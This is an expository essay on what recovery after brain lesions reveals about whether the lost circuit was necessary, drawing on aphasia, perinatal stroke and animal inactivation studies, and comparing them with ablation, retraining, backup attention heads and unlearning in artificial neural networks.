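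It is also doubtful that the boy lost language the second time. He answered questions with correct signs, counted out his age on the doctor's fingers and wrote his name. But he could not purse his lips, and he had trouble swallowing. This suggests that he could not speak because his mouth and tongue were paralyzed, which was Barlow's explanation. Barlow thought that either hemisphere could control the mouth muscles on both sides, so speech failed permanently only when both hemispheres were damaged. On that account, the right hemisphere had shared control from the start and did not take over after the left was damaged.

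The neurologist Henry Charlton Bastian raised two more objections in 1898. Ten days seemed too short for a complete transfer of speech, and Barlow had not recorded whether the boy was right-handed. If he was not, his right hemisphere might always have been dominant for speech. A later physician described the boy as right-handed, but Hellal and Lorch could not establish how the physician knew.

In 1971 Marcel Kinsbourne tested the idea by injecting amobarbital, a sedative, into the artery that supplies one hemisphere, which shuts down most of that hemisphere for a few minutes. In most right-handed people, only an injection on the left stops speech. Kinsbourne found that right-handed men with aphasia after left-sided strokes kept talking after an injection on the left but stopped after one on the right.

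Kinsbourne's report covered only three patients, all of whom still had aphasia, so it suggests that the right hemisphere can produce the faulty speech of aphasia, but not that it can restore normal speech. When an injection anesthetizes the right hemisphere and the left is already damaged, a patient might also stop talking because too little of the brain is working. Giving the injection to a recovered patient would be a better test, particularly if the patient could still follow instructions while unable to speak.

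Second strokes provide some further evidence. *Transcranial brain stimulation (TMS and tDCS) for post-stroke aphasia rehabilitation* (2014) cites adults who had recovered well from aphasia but got worse again after damage to the right hemisphere. Right-sided strokes rarely cause aphasia in right-handed people with no history of it, a comparison roughly equivalent to the control lesion in intact animals. But the evidence is a handful of case reports, and doctors are more likely to publish a striking relapse than a second stroke that left speech unchanged.

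### What scans of adults show

Brain scan studies can include many more patients, but they measure activity without showing whether the patient needs it. The early studies were also small. *Neural Bases of Language Recovery After Stroke* (2025) describes a study of seven people who had largely recovered within five months. During a task about word meanings, they had significantly more activity in the right hemisphere than healthy people did, while the increase in the left hemisphere was not significant. Studies of other small groups have had conflicting results.

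Studies may have reached opposite conclusions about the right hemisphere partly because they scanned patients at different stages of recovery. In 2006 Dorothee Saur and colleagues scanned the same 14 patients about two days, two weeks and ten months after a stroke. Activity in the left language areas was weak at first. By two weeks it had risen on both sides, most of all in the right-hemisphere counterpart of Broca's area. By ten months the peak had returned to the left, and the patients' language had improved further.

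Changes like these are hard to interpret because the patients' performance changes too. A patient who understands little of what she hears may show weak activity because she has given up on the task, while one who can just manage it may show extra activity because she is concentrating. Wilson and Schneck (2020), in *Neuroplasticity in Post-Stroke Aphasia*, reviewed 86 imaging studies containing 561 relevant analyses. This problem was widespread, as were comparison tasks that did not isolate language and failures to correct for the number of statistical tests. They found modest evidence that left language areas resume their function over time, but no compelling evidence from repeated scans that the language network reorganises. *Naturalistic language assessment and brain-network biomarkers in post-stroke aphasia* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion.

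*Independent contributions of language activations in left and right temporal cortex* (2026) reports a larger experiment that addressed the problem of performance by having a computer adjust the task's difficulty to how well each person did. The researchers scanned 70 people with aphasia and 45 without. The back of the left temporal lobe was less active in the people with aphasia, and those with more activity there had better language. As the title indicates, activity in the right temporal lobe made a separate contribution.

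The finding in the right temporal lobe is the best recent sign that the right hemisphere helps adults with aphasia, but it does not establish takeover, because the researchers scanned each person at only one stage. Some patients may have had a more active right temporal lobe before the stroke and so lost less language initially.

Tilton-Bolowsky and colleagues conclude that patients generally recover best when enough of the left hemisphere's language network survives, and that those with too much damage there often use part of the right hemisphere instead. They cite a meta-analysis in which activity in the right frontal lobe was more extensive in patients who had lost Broca's area than in those who had kept it. As with the hand, activity on the undamaged side may therefore be a sign of severe damage rather than a cause of poor recovery.

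Therapists disagree about whether to encourage the right hemisphere or suppress it. Some use singing, drawing or movements of the left hand to engage it. In one experiment with 34 people with moderate to profound aphasia, two such treatments both improved naming. But Tilton-Bolowsky and colleagues, who favour this approach, acknowledge there is little evidence that such treatments strengthen the right-hemisphere network. Other therapists use magnetic pulses to suppress the right frontal lobe, on the theory that it inhibits the left. *Right hemisphere involvement in intensive aphasia therapy outcomes* (2026) reports that this seems to help overall, but not in every patient. Meta-analyses of brain stimulation for aphasia generally find a small benefit, but this does not settle whether the right hemisphere helps or hinders recovery.

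### Stroke around the time of birth

Around the time of birth, about one baby in 4,000 has a stroke caused by a blocked artery, according to Georgetown University Medical Center's *After Stroke in an Infant's Brain* (2022). If the stroke destroys the left language areas, the child may still learn to talk normally. This shows what the rest of the brain can do when the usual areas are missing, although it is not strictly recovery, because a newborn has no language to lose.

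*Language and developmental plasticity after perinatal stroke* (Newport, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues, 2022) reports on 15 people aged 9 to 26 who had survived a perinatal stroke. Each had lost at least a third of the cortex supplied by the left middle cerebral artery. The comparison group was 12 of their healthy siblings. In the scanner, participants heard sentences such as "A big gray animal is an elephant" and pressed a button if the sentence was true. They also heard the sentences played backwards, so that the researchers could subtract the brain's response to sound alone.

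All 12 siblings processed the sentences mainly on the left, while 14 of the 15 stroke survivors did so mainly on the right. The active areas on the right roughly mirrored the usual language areas. The exception was one of the two people with the smallest strokes, who used mainly the left. The other used both sides, but the right somewhat more. Several survivors had enough healthy tissue on the left for part of the language network to have developed there, yet their whole network was on the right.

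The survivors' language was close to normal. In the scanner, they judged 95 per cent of the sentences correctly, compared with 97 per cent for their siblings. They also did as well as their siblings on difficult sentences with one clause inside another, such as "the boy the dog chased is tall". They were significantly worse on only one test, an easy one on which they scored 98 per cent and their siblings 99.7. With groups this small, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate deficit. They also chose tests that made little demand on memory and problem-solving, in which the survivors were mildly impaired.

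The survivors' right hemispheres still did their usual job of recognising emotion in a speaker's voice. The survivors did this almost as accurately as their siblings, at 91 and 93 per cent. Processing sentences and recognising emotion both used the right frontal and temporal lobes, but in largely separate patches. When Newport and colleagues flipped the siblings' sentence maps onto the right hemisphere, the flipped maps overlapped much more with the areas for emotion. The two tasks had apparently come to use separate areas as the survivors' right hemispheres developed.

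Language sometimes stays in the left hemisphere after an early injury there. *The role of early left-brain injury in determining lateralization of cerebral speech functions* (1977) reports results from the same kind of injection that Kinsbourne used, in 134 patients with early damage to the left hemisphere. A third of the patients were right-handed, and 81 per cent of these still depended on the left hemisphere for speech, as did nearly a third of the others. Overall, this was almost half of the group.

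This is stronger evidence about each patient than a scan, because the injection shows which hemisphere the patient needs for language. But these patients' damage did not necessarily include the language areas, and they all had severe epilepsy, which Newport and colleagues excluded from their study. The two results are compatible if language usually moves to the right hemisphere only after a large stroke in the left language areas. Most of the earlier research that linked the best language skills to the left hemisphere also included many children with injuries deep in the brain, which largely spare the cortex. In *Right Structural and Functional Reorganization in Four-Year-Old Children with Perinatal Arterial Ischemic Stroke* (2019), by contrast, children whose language pathways had shifted further to the right had better language skills.

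### New function or existing capacity

One interpretation is that young cortex is uncommitted and can take on functions it would not otherwise have had. Eric Lenneberg argued in 1967 that the two hemispheres begin with equal potential for language and that the left gradually becomes dominant. On this view, a stroke in adulthood comes too late for the right hemisphere to take over language, because it has already specialised in other functions.

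Makin and Krakauer argue that the right hemisphere could process language all along and does more of it after a left-hemisphere stroke. By their criteria this is not reorganisation, because the right hemisphere performs no new computation. They point out that children with damage only on the right can also have language problems, which suggests that the right side normally contributes. They also describe a person born without a left temporal lobe who processed language in right-hemisphere areas that healthy people also use, though less strongly. Most babies who have a stroke are left with lasting impairments of movement, thought or other abilities. If infant cortex could take on any function, those abilities should return as readily as language.

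Newport and colleagues call their finding reorganisation, but their explanation is close to Makin and Krakauer's. They propose that language can develop in the right hemisphere because young children use both hemispheres for it, and that this becomes harder as the left hemisphere gains control. They also stress that language appeared only in the right-hemisphere areas that mirror the usual language areas, however much of the left hemisphere the stroke had destroyed.

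Martin, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues (2022), in *A Weak Shadow of Early Life Language Processing*, looked for this shared activity in 39 healthy children aged 4 to 13 and 14 young adults. Activity on the right is usually too weak in adults to pass the statistical threshold for a brain map, so the researchers compared equal numbers of the most active points on each side, whatever their strength. In both children and adults, the pattern on the right resembled a mirror image of the pattern on the left.

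This supports the idea of an existing capacity, but weak activity in an area does not prove that the area could process sentences alone. The activity might reflect signals from the left hemisphere. The youngest children were four years old and already spoke fluently, so their scans cannot show what the right hemisphere could do at birth.

If adults keep the right hemisphere's capacity for language, it is puzzling that they use it so poorly after a stroke. Makin and Krakauer suggest that adults may lack the heightened plasticity of early life, or that the connections of the right-hemisphere areas may make them less suited to language. A treatment that makes the adult brain more plastic might help if the first explanation is correct, but would achieve less if the second is.

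Children who lose the language areas in both hemispheres very early could provide a better test of the two interpretations. If they developed normal language using cortex that does not usually process it, existing capacity in the mirror-image areas could not explain this. If they did not, infant cortex would seem much less flexible than Lenneberg's idea might suggest, although such extensive damage could also impair language for other reasons.

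## What recovery shows about the need for the original circuit

Recovery without a circuit does not show that the circuit was unnecessary before the injury. People who had a large left-hemisphere stroke around birth can speak almost normally without the usual language areas, but adults who lose those areas often lose much of their speech. If a monkey loses a skill when an infarct destroys circuit A, then regains it although A has not grown back, the initial loss still suggests that the monkey needed A before the infarct. The same caution applies to an artificial neural network that regains an ability after researchers remove part of it and retrain the rest.

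Recovery does not show that the original circuit wasn't needed, because the loss and the recovery are evidence about the brain at different times, and "needed" can mean more than one thing.

### Three meanings of "necessary"

Lesions can be evidence that a circuit is necessary in the sense that the brain, as it is at a given time, cannot do something without it. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* gives the example of H.M., who could no longer form new memories after surgeons removed part of his temporal lobes, mainly the hippocampus. Researchers inferred that the hippocampus is crucial for forming new memories in the intact brain, but this inference does not cover a damaged brain that has had time to adjust.

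An animal may also need a circuit to learn an ability but not to perform it afterwards. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) describes rats that learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Rats need their motor cortex to learn this skill, but they can still perform it if they lose the motor cortex after learning it. Lashley's rats, by contrast, needed the visual cortex to keep the habit of choosing the lit alley but not to learn it.

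Finally, "necessary" can mean irreplaceable, meaning that nothing else in the brain could ever support the ability, regardless of training or time. Recovery refutes only this claim, because the others do not cover the brain after recovery. An animal that relearns a skill without A may be using traces that the original learning left elsewhere, so relearning does not show that the animal could have learned the skill without A in the first place. To test that, an experimenter has to remove A before the animal first learns the skill.

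In 2018 Yoshihara and Yoshihara argued that neuroscientists misapply the phrase "necessary and sufficient", which comes from genetics, and should stop using it. Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, disagreed. In work on recovery, the word "necessary" does little harm if researchers specify which brain and what time they mean.

### A toy case with two circuits

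Suppose a monkey can grasp only if the motor neurons of its hand receive at least 8 units of drive. Circuit A supplies 10 units and circuit B supplies 1.

| State of the brain | Drive from A | Drive from B | Total | Can the monkey grasp? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 10 | 1 | 11 | Yes |
| B removed from the intact brain | 10 | 0 | 10 | Yes |
| A just destroyed | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| After training without A | 0 | 9 | 9 | Yes |
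| B removed after recovery | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

The monkey needed circuit A but not circuit B before the injury, and it needed B after it recovered. Similarly, the mice in Zeiler and colleagues' study needed medial premotor cortex only after a stroke in M1.

In this example, training strengthens an existing connection, which is how Makin and Krakauer think the brain recovers. But the monkey would pass and fail the same tests if B had started at 0 and grown new fibres to the hand. Removing circuits can therefore show which circuit the monkey depends on, but not whether the cortex has reorganised in their sense.

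Now suppose that B supplied 9 units from the start. Removing A leaves 9 and removing B leaves 10, so the monkey can still grasp after losing either circuit, but not after losing both. An experimenter who removes one part at a time, which *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* describes as the usual approach, would conclude that neither matters. According to *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*, deficits that appear only after particular combinations of lesions are typical of systems in which different parts can do the same job. *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action* reports a similar effect in mice, where silencing two forelimb areas together, even with weaker light, impaired performance more than silencing either alone.

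Researchers can address this problem by comparing many combinations of damage, the approach discussed in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*. In a standard measure from game theory, each circuit's score is the average difference it makes over every order in which the circuits could be added. If B supplies 9 units, whichever circuit comes first makes the grasp possible and the other adds nothing, so each scores one half. If B supplies only 1 unit, A scores 1 and B scores 0. These scores also apply only to one period, so an experimenter would have to recalculate them after the monkey recovered.

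### Whether the missing circuit did the work

The toy case treats A and B as independent, but removing one part of a brain changes how the others behave. The British psychologist Richard Gregory made this objection to lesion studies in 1961. In a later interview for Web of Stories, he compared the brain to a radio that howls when someone takes out a component. The remaining parts now form a different system and work differently within it, so it would be wrong to call the missing component a howl suppressor. Wolff and Ölveczky (2018), in *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations*, likewise warn that causal experiments are hard to interpret when a function is spread over a large network.

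Suppose that A sends no commands to the hand, but its steady input keeps B working. B supplies 10 units while A is active, falls to 1 when A is suddenly lost, and climbs back to 9 as it adjusts. The monkey loses its grasp and regains it, as in the previous case, although B controlled the hand throughout. Removing B before the injury would distinguish the two cases, because it would leave 10 units if A controls the hand but none if A only supports B.

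Otchy and colleagues found support for this second kind of case in zebra finches. A brain area called HVC controls the timing of the birds' song and receives input from another area, Nif. When the experimenters silenced Nif with muscimol in five birds, the song broke down into something like the babbling of young birds. They destroyed Nif in five other birds, which began singing again two days later and sang almost normally. These birds had not practised in between, so they could not have relearned the song.

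To see what happened during those two days, the experimenters recorded from HVC in four more birds while destroying Nif on one side. Activity in HVC dropped immediately. The birds started singing again after about an hour. Some of their early songs were badly distorted, but the song was reliably back to normal by the second day. The pattern of activity in HVC also returned. A computer model in which HVC neurons adjusted their own excitability reproduced much of this recovery, though other mechanisms could have contributed.

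Otchy and colleagues call an area like Nif permissive because the animal needs its activity for a time, but the area supplies none of the information the behaviour requires. They call an area that does supply such information instructive. For the first day or so the birds needed Nif to sing properly, even though it did not hold the song. The argument from recovery is therefore close to the truth about Nif, but recovery alone would not have been enough to show this. The evidence is that the birds recovered without practice, together with the recordings from HVC.

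Some researchers have taken recovery from a permanent lesion as a sign that the damaged area was permissive. But Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022), in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, point out that other circuits could also take over from an instructive area.

### Switching the circuit back on

After a permanent lesion, researchers can't restore the destroyed tissue to see whether the animal would use it again. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* by using light to reversibly silence the primary visual cortex of 13 mice. The mice had learned to lick when a striped patch appeared on a screen, and the researchers measured how much contrast the mice needed to detect it.

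For six days, the researchers used light to silence the visual cortex for a few seconds on a third of the trials. The mice did much worse on those trials. For another six days, the researchers silenced the cortex throughout each daily session but left it active between sessions, and the mice's performance recovered. When the researchers went back to brief silencing, the deficit returned.

The toy case does not predict this last result. If training had only raised B to 9 units, switching A back on would give a total of 19, and briefly silencing A would leave 9, enough for the task. The mice apparently used the substitute only while the visual cortex stayed silent, and went back to the visual cortex once it was available. Quintana and colleagues call the visual cortex the default circuit for the task.

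The mice's hit rate in the first fifth of a session was about the same as at the end of the session before. If the visual cortex were only permissive, and the mice had recovered because another area adjusted to its silence, they should have started each session badly, because the adjustment should have worn off between sessions, when the visual cortex was active again. An adjustment that took only a few minutes could have escaped this check, but that seems unlikely because half a session of continuous silencing on the changeover day had brought no clear improvement.

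A bigger weakness is that the light did not silence the cortex completely. In recordings from three mice, sustained light reduced firing by about 76 per cent, so the mice may have learned to use the activity that remained. Another seven mice regained much of their contrast sensitivity after the researchers removed the visual cortex on one side, which suggests that other areas can help, though the mice whose cortex was silenced with light may not have used those areas.

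### Whether the same ability returned

If the animal regains its score by another method, its recovery doesn't show whether it still needs A for the original ability. For example, a patient who reaches a cup by leaning forward may still be unable to extend her elbow without the tissue she lost.

The same problem arises in hearing. Slonina and colleagues describe experiments in which animals had to distinguish sounds that rose in pitch from sounds that fell. When both sounds covered the same range of frequencies, damage to the auditory cortex severely impaired the animals. When the ranges overlapped only partly, the impairment was mild, because the animals could judge by the first or last frequency without detecting the direction of change. An animal that discovered this shortcut after a lesion would seem to have recovered the ability to detect direction, even though it had not.

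Recovery can also be limited to the task the animal practises. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) silenced an area called LIP in one hemisphere of four macaques. The monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, or which of two spots had appeared first, and answered by looking left or right. At first they chose the side opposite the silenced area too rarely, but this bias faded over a few hundred trials even though LIP remained silent.

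At the end of the experiment, the researchers offered two of the monkeys a treat on each side. Both still strongly preferred the one on the same side as the silenced area. They had found a way to make the practised decision with much of LIP silenced, but they still did not give both sides equal weight in general. Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that "causation does not imply necessity". LIP normally contributed to the decision, but the monkeys could replace its contribution, at least on that task.

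### Whether all of the circuit was gone

A claim that an animal recovered without A also needs checking, because part of A may have survived. Suppose a lesion destroys nine-tenths of A, leaving 1 unit of drive, and training raises the surviving part's drive to 9. The monkey has recovered without most of A, but the rest of A still moves its hand. This possibility is serious because Hoogewoud and colleagues found that silencing what remained of M1 affected the recovered grasp of all seven of their macaques.

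Incomplete silencing can also make an area seem unimportant from the start. Two earlier groups silenced LIP and found little or no bias in monkeys' decisions. Jeurissen and colleagues silenced about one and a half times as much tissue and found a large bias. They suspect that the earlier injections spared many of the relevant neurons, which let the monkeys compensate faster.

The brain can compensate for a loss quickly enough to hide it completely. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) used light to suppress small clusters of neurons in MT, an area that responds to visual motion. Two monkeys became slightly less likely to choose the direction those neurons preferred. The effect faded over tens of minutes and was largely absent when the monkeys watched the moving dots for more than 350 milliseconds. If the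 researchers had used only long displays, they might have concluded that the neurons contributed nothing.

### When the ability does not return

Even if recovery does not show that the original circuit was unnecessary, a lasting deficit does not necessarily show that it is irreplaceable, because the experiment may have ended too soon. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023) permanently silenced some of the inhibitory neurons in a song area of zebra finches. The song was severely disrupted for about two months and then recovered, although those neurons remained silent. If the experiment had ended after six weeks, the disruption would have looked permanent.

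A lesion of A may also harm the circuits that could have replaced it. In Quintana and colleagues' study, the seven lesioned mice did not recover completely within ten days, and many neurons had died in the part of the thalamus that sends visual signals to the missing cortex. This secondary damage may have caused their remaining deficit. Mice whose visual cortex was silenced but not lesioned recovered fully, which fits this explanation. However, their visual cortex was still partly active, and this could also explain their recovery.

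Animals can recover better after a brain area is destroyed than after it is silenced. Quintana and colleagues cite an experiment in which mice could again tell tones apart within hours of losing the auditory cortex, but not after the same period of continuous silencing. Slonina and colleagues suggest this may be because other areas keep responding to the weak, uninformative signals from a partly silenced area as if they were normal, whereas a destroyed area sends no signals. In such a case, the silenced area's remaining activity prevents recovery, so the failure to recover is little evidence about what could replace that area.

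An intact area may even inhibit the tissue that could take over a lost function. In 1966 James Sprague removed a large part of the visual cortex on one side of cats' brains, and the cats ignored objects on the side opposite the lesion. They began to turn towards these objects again after he removed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the gaze, on the other side of the brain. The usual explanation is that the second lesion freed the remaining colliculus from inhibition. After the first operation alone, the visual cortex would have seemed irreplaceable for this behaviour.

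Results like this also undermine double dissociation, a respected form of evidence. *Methods matter* explains that researchers look for a lesion that impairs one ability but not a second, and another lesion that does the reverse. In *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000) studied how local damage reduces activity across a connected network. In related work, Young and colleagues modelled the brain's orienting systems, reproduced their paradoxical responses to lesions, and concluded that even double dissociations are unreliable. Each lesion also changes the undamaged areas, so two distinct deficits do not prove that the two damaged areas performed the two functions.

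The strongest evidence that a circuit is irreplaceable is anatomical. If a disease kills every motor neuron that drives a finger muscle, no part of the cortex can make that muscle contract. The cortex usually has several routes to the same muscle, so the claim that a cortical circuit is irreplaceable has to be based on repeated failures to recover, with long follow-up and different kinds of training. Even then, recovery under a new treatment could disprove the claim.

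### Observations that would settle a case

To show that an intact animal used A for an ability and that B took over after A was lost, researchers would need the following observations.

1. Silencing A in the intact animal abolishes the ability, which does not return until the animal has practised. A return without practice would suggest that other areas had only been recovering from shock. This works best for an unusual skill, because an animal practises ordinary movements all day.
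2. No part of A survives the lesion, or silencing the surviving part has no effect on the recovered animal.
3. Films and muscle recordings show the original movement, or, for an ability such as hearing, the test rules out shortcuts.
4. B passes the second-lesion test with both of its controls: intact animals, and recovered animals with a different area silenced.

If the experimenters silence A reversibly, they can switch it back on after the animal recovers and then silence it again. A renewed deficit suggests that A is still the default circuit. If the animal keeps the ability, it may have learned to use B permanently, or A may have been only permissive.

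Murata and colleagues' macaques come fairly close to this standard, because they needed parts of ventral premotor cortex only after the M1 lesion. But cortex beside the lesion also contributed later, so premotor cortex was not the only possible substitute.

The evidence from Friel and Nudo's squirrel monkeys is much weaker. Shock to the surviving part of the hand area could explain some of the monkeys' early clumsiness, and most of them changed their technique. Their recovery shows that they could get food out of a well without the destroyed tissue, but not that they could have kept their old grip without it or that they weren't using it before the infarct.

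## Artificial networks that regain removed abilities after retraining

An artificial neural network is a computer program, so researchers can damage it, watch it recover, and then start again with an identical, undamaged copy, which they cannot do with a monkey. The network consists of simple elements called units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the signals it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes on a value that depends on the total. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the correct answer and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. Ablation removes units or connections, often by setting their weights to zero. Fine-tuning is further training, usually brief, of an already trained network.

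Networks that lose an ability through ablation often regain it after brief retraining. The surviving units may have already contained most of what the ability required, so the recovery is not necessarily takeover, even though it looks like it.

### Words that return without practice

Psychologists began retraining damaged networks to model patients with brain injuries. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski trained a network to link written words to their meanings, then damaged it by adding random noise to its weights. When they retrained it on some of the words, it also improved on the words they had left out of the retraining.

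A network with only two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose the output for word A equals the first weight, and the output for word B equals the sum of both weights. Damage adds an error of 4 to the first weight and 2 to the second, so the output is wrong by 4 for A and by 6 for B. Retraining on A alone corrects the first weight, which reduces the error for B to 2. Retraining on A does not always help B. If the errors were 4 and −4, they would cancel out for B, and correcting only the first would make B worse. But over many cases of random damage, the average squared error for B falls by half, because retraining removes one of two equally large sources of error.

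Stone and Jupp prove in *Free-Lunch Learning* that this effect must occur when a network stores associations in distributed form, with each weight helping to store many of them. *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (1998) distinguishes such recovery from generalisation, which does not depend on earlier learning. In the example, B improved because the second weight was still nearly right from the original training. If the network had never learned B, getting A right would have helped with B only by luck or if the two words had related meanings.

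### Which words to practise

Something similar happened to EE, a 40-year-old patient who had trouble getting from written words to their meanings after a fall damaged the left side of his brain. In 1989 Coltheart and Byng chose 24 words containing "ough", which are hard to read aloud without knowing what they mean. EE studied 12 of them on cards with pictures as reminders, such as a tree for "bough". His score rose from 4 to 12 on the studied words and from 1 to 7 on the other 12. In a second experiment with different words, he improved from 44 to 100 per cent on those he studied and from 44 to 85 per cent on the rest. His scores on these words had been stable before the therapy, so spontaneous recovery is an unlikely explanation. But other patients have improved only on the words they practised, and some have struggled to relearn even those.

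Plaut (1992), in *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, used a network to investigate why patients differ. He later expanded the work into a journal article of the same title (1996). The network turned the spelling of 40 short words into features of their meanings. One set of connections led from the letters to a middle layer. Another set, the clean-up connections, turned a roughly correct meaning into the exact one. Plaut removed either 30 per cent of the connections from the letters or 50 per cent of the clean-up connections. Either lesion reduced the network's accuracy to about 20 per cent of the words. He then retrained it on half the words, and repeated this for 20 different lesions of each kind.

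After clean-up lesions, the network passed 90 per cent on the practised words in fewer than 20 rounds of training, and its score on the unpractised words rose from 20 to 68 per cent. After lesions near the letters, the network took more than 40 rounds to pass 90 per cent on the practised words, and its score on the unpractised words did not improve. According to Plaut, words with similar meanings need similar clean-up, so a correction that helps with "cat" also helps with "dog". Corrections near the letters don't generalize in this way, because words that look alike, such as "cat" and "cot", can mean different things.

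Plaut suggests that the amount of generalisation could show where a patient's impairment lies. Testing this requires independent evidence of the location, because a therapist who infers the location from the generalisation cannot then use the same generalisation to confirm it.

A second simulation, with 100 artificial words, compared words whose meanings were typical of their category with words whose meanings were not. Retraining on atypical words generalised better, while retraining on typical ones made the network worse at the atypical words it had not practised. Plaut compares the words to scattered points, where the average of the outlying points is close to the centre but the average of the central points is far from the outliers. If patients respond as the network did, teaching them "penguin" should produce more general improvement than teaching them "robin".

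Psychologists often test patients months after the injury, when the patients have partly recovered, so a freshly damaged network may be the wrong comparison. In *Exploring the impact of plasticity-related recovery after brain damage*, Welbourne and Lambon Ralph therefore damaged a reading network and retrained it before comparing it with patients. They wanted to reproduce surface dyslexia, in which people mainly misread uncommon words with irregular spellings, such as "yacht".

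### Language models that lost half their units

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tried a much larger ablation in three small language models. They fine-tuned each model for three epochs, or passes through the training data, to mark the names of people, places and organisations in text. They then ranked the units by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model for up to eight epochs. In one model, DistilGPT2, they also removed half the units at random for comparison.

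The table shows the average F1 score over three runs. This score is high only if the model finds most of the names and most of what it marks is correct. The maximum is 1.

| Stage | DistilBERT, chosen units | DistilGPT2, chosen units | DistilGPT2, random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After ablation | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
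| After 8 epochs of retraining | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost the ability almost completely and regained nearly all of it in two epochs. The DistilGPT2 results are harder to interpret. Removing the chosen units lowered the model's score by 0.049 points, while removing random ones lowered it by 0.224. This suggests that the chosen units mattered less than random ones to the task as a whole, although Lo and colleagues regard the drop after removing the chosen units as confirmation that these were important. The chosen units may still have mattered more for place names, since the scores cover names of all kinds.

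The difference may be due to which layers the units came from. In DistilGPT2, only about 1 per cent of the units that responded most strongly to place names were in the first of seven layers, on which all later layers depend. A random selection would take about 14 per cent from that layer.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) shows how much the choice of control can matter in ablations of attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another. In one model, removing a group of 443 heads eliminated 97 per cent of the benefit the model got from repeated text. Removing a control group of the same size, drawn from the remaining heads, eliminated only 3 per cent. Removing another control group, matched by layer, eliminated 91 per cent, but half of its heads were also in the group under test. Some overlap was unavoidable because the tested group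 was too large to match layer by layer using only the remaining heads.

The speed of recovery in Lo and colleagues' experiment is also hard to judge. The models had learned the task in three epochs, so relearning most of it in two is not obviously fast. DistilGPT2 ended above its original score, probably because it had not finished learning before the ablation. An intact copy might have improved as much with eight more epochs.

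Lo and colleagues describe setting the weights to zero but do not state that they kept them there during retraining. If some removed units grew back as a result, part of the recovery would be regrowth rather than takeover. The algorithm changes a unit's outgoing weights in proportion to the unit's activity, and the error signal reaches its incoming weights through the outgoing ones. Training can therefore restore a unit's incoming or outgoing weights if only one of the two sets is zero. If both are zero, they usually stay there unless a constant term keeps the unit active.

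The researchers found that after retraining, the strongest responses to place names had moved from the last layer of DistilBERT towards the middle. However, they scored each unit by its rank within the model, so removing the top half automatically raises the rank of the rest. A relative threshold can shift a cortical map after an infarct in much the same way. Their examples of individual units are more convincing. One unit in DistilBERT had responded strongly to "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining it also responded strongly to "Maltese" and "Damascus", and after eight it responded to "Maltese", "Bronze" and "Egyptian".

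Units that came to respond to place names during retraining had tended to respond to similar words before, though Lo and colleagues caution that the relationship is unclear. If it holds, the model mainly built on responses it already had. The researchers did not ablate the units with the new responses, so they could not tell whether the retrained model needed them.

### Backups that work at once

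Some networks compensate for an ablation without retraining. Given a sentence in which John and Mary go to a shop and John gives someone a drink, GPT-2 small, an early language model, correctly predicts "Mary" as the recipient's name. Three attention heads do much of the copying of the name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three changes the model's preference for the correct name by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate.

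To find such backups, Gong and colleagues ablated each of the other heads twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the three main heads, and looked for heads that mattered more the second time. Second-lesion tests in animals follow the same logic when they use the same lesion in intact animals as a control. The method ranked a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. When they first removed three different heads, whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to 40 per cent. The result therefore depended on which heads they removed first, not just on how much damage the removal did.

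Such backups might already be active before the damage, rather than switching on in response to it. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found that many components that seem to compensate for an ablation already oppose the main signal in the intact model, and that ablation merely releases this opposition. Injury can similarly unmask existing connections in the cortex.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit it had identified for the concept of animacy from four models, then repeated the search. The second search found almost nothing that could do the same job, although it might have missed a backup spread over many connections.

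### Erased or only suppressed

A network can also lose an ability while all its units survive. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on wrong answers to the task with the two names until it preferred the wrong name. When they retrained it on correct answers, the original heads resumed their roles more strongly than before. Chhabra and colleagues call this neuroplasticity, but it is more like the recovery of intact tissue from diaschisis, because no other units had to take over.

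The same question arises when developers train a model to stop revealing private information, a process called unlearning. The model may have lost the information, or it may still contain it but suppress it. Suppose some units raise an answer's score by 10 and others lower it by 12. The total is −2, so the model does not give the answer. A second model, with no units that raise the score and some that lower it by 2, would behave the same way, but only the first model still stores the information.

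Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for this difference after several common unlearning methods. They estimated each unit's influence on the facts the model was supposed to forget by multiplying the unit's activity by how sharply the answer's probability would change with a small change in that activity. The units that supported the answer largely kept their influence, while the influence of opposing units grew more. Erasure should mainly have weakened the supporting units.

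These estimates are less direct than ablation, because the effect of a small change can differ from that of silencing a unit. But Yang and colleagues also tested an unlearning method that limited the growth of opposing influence. It generally made the facts less likely to return during later training, which supports their explanation.

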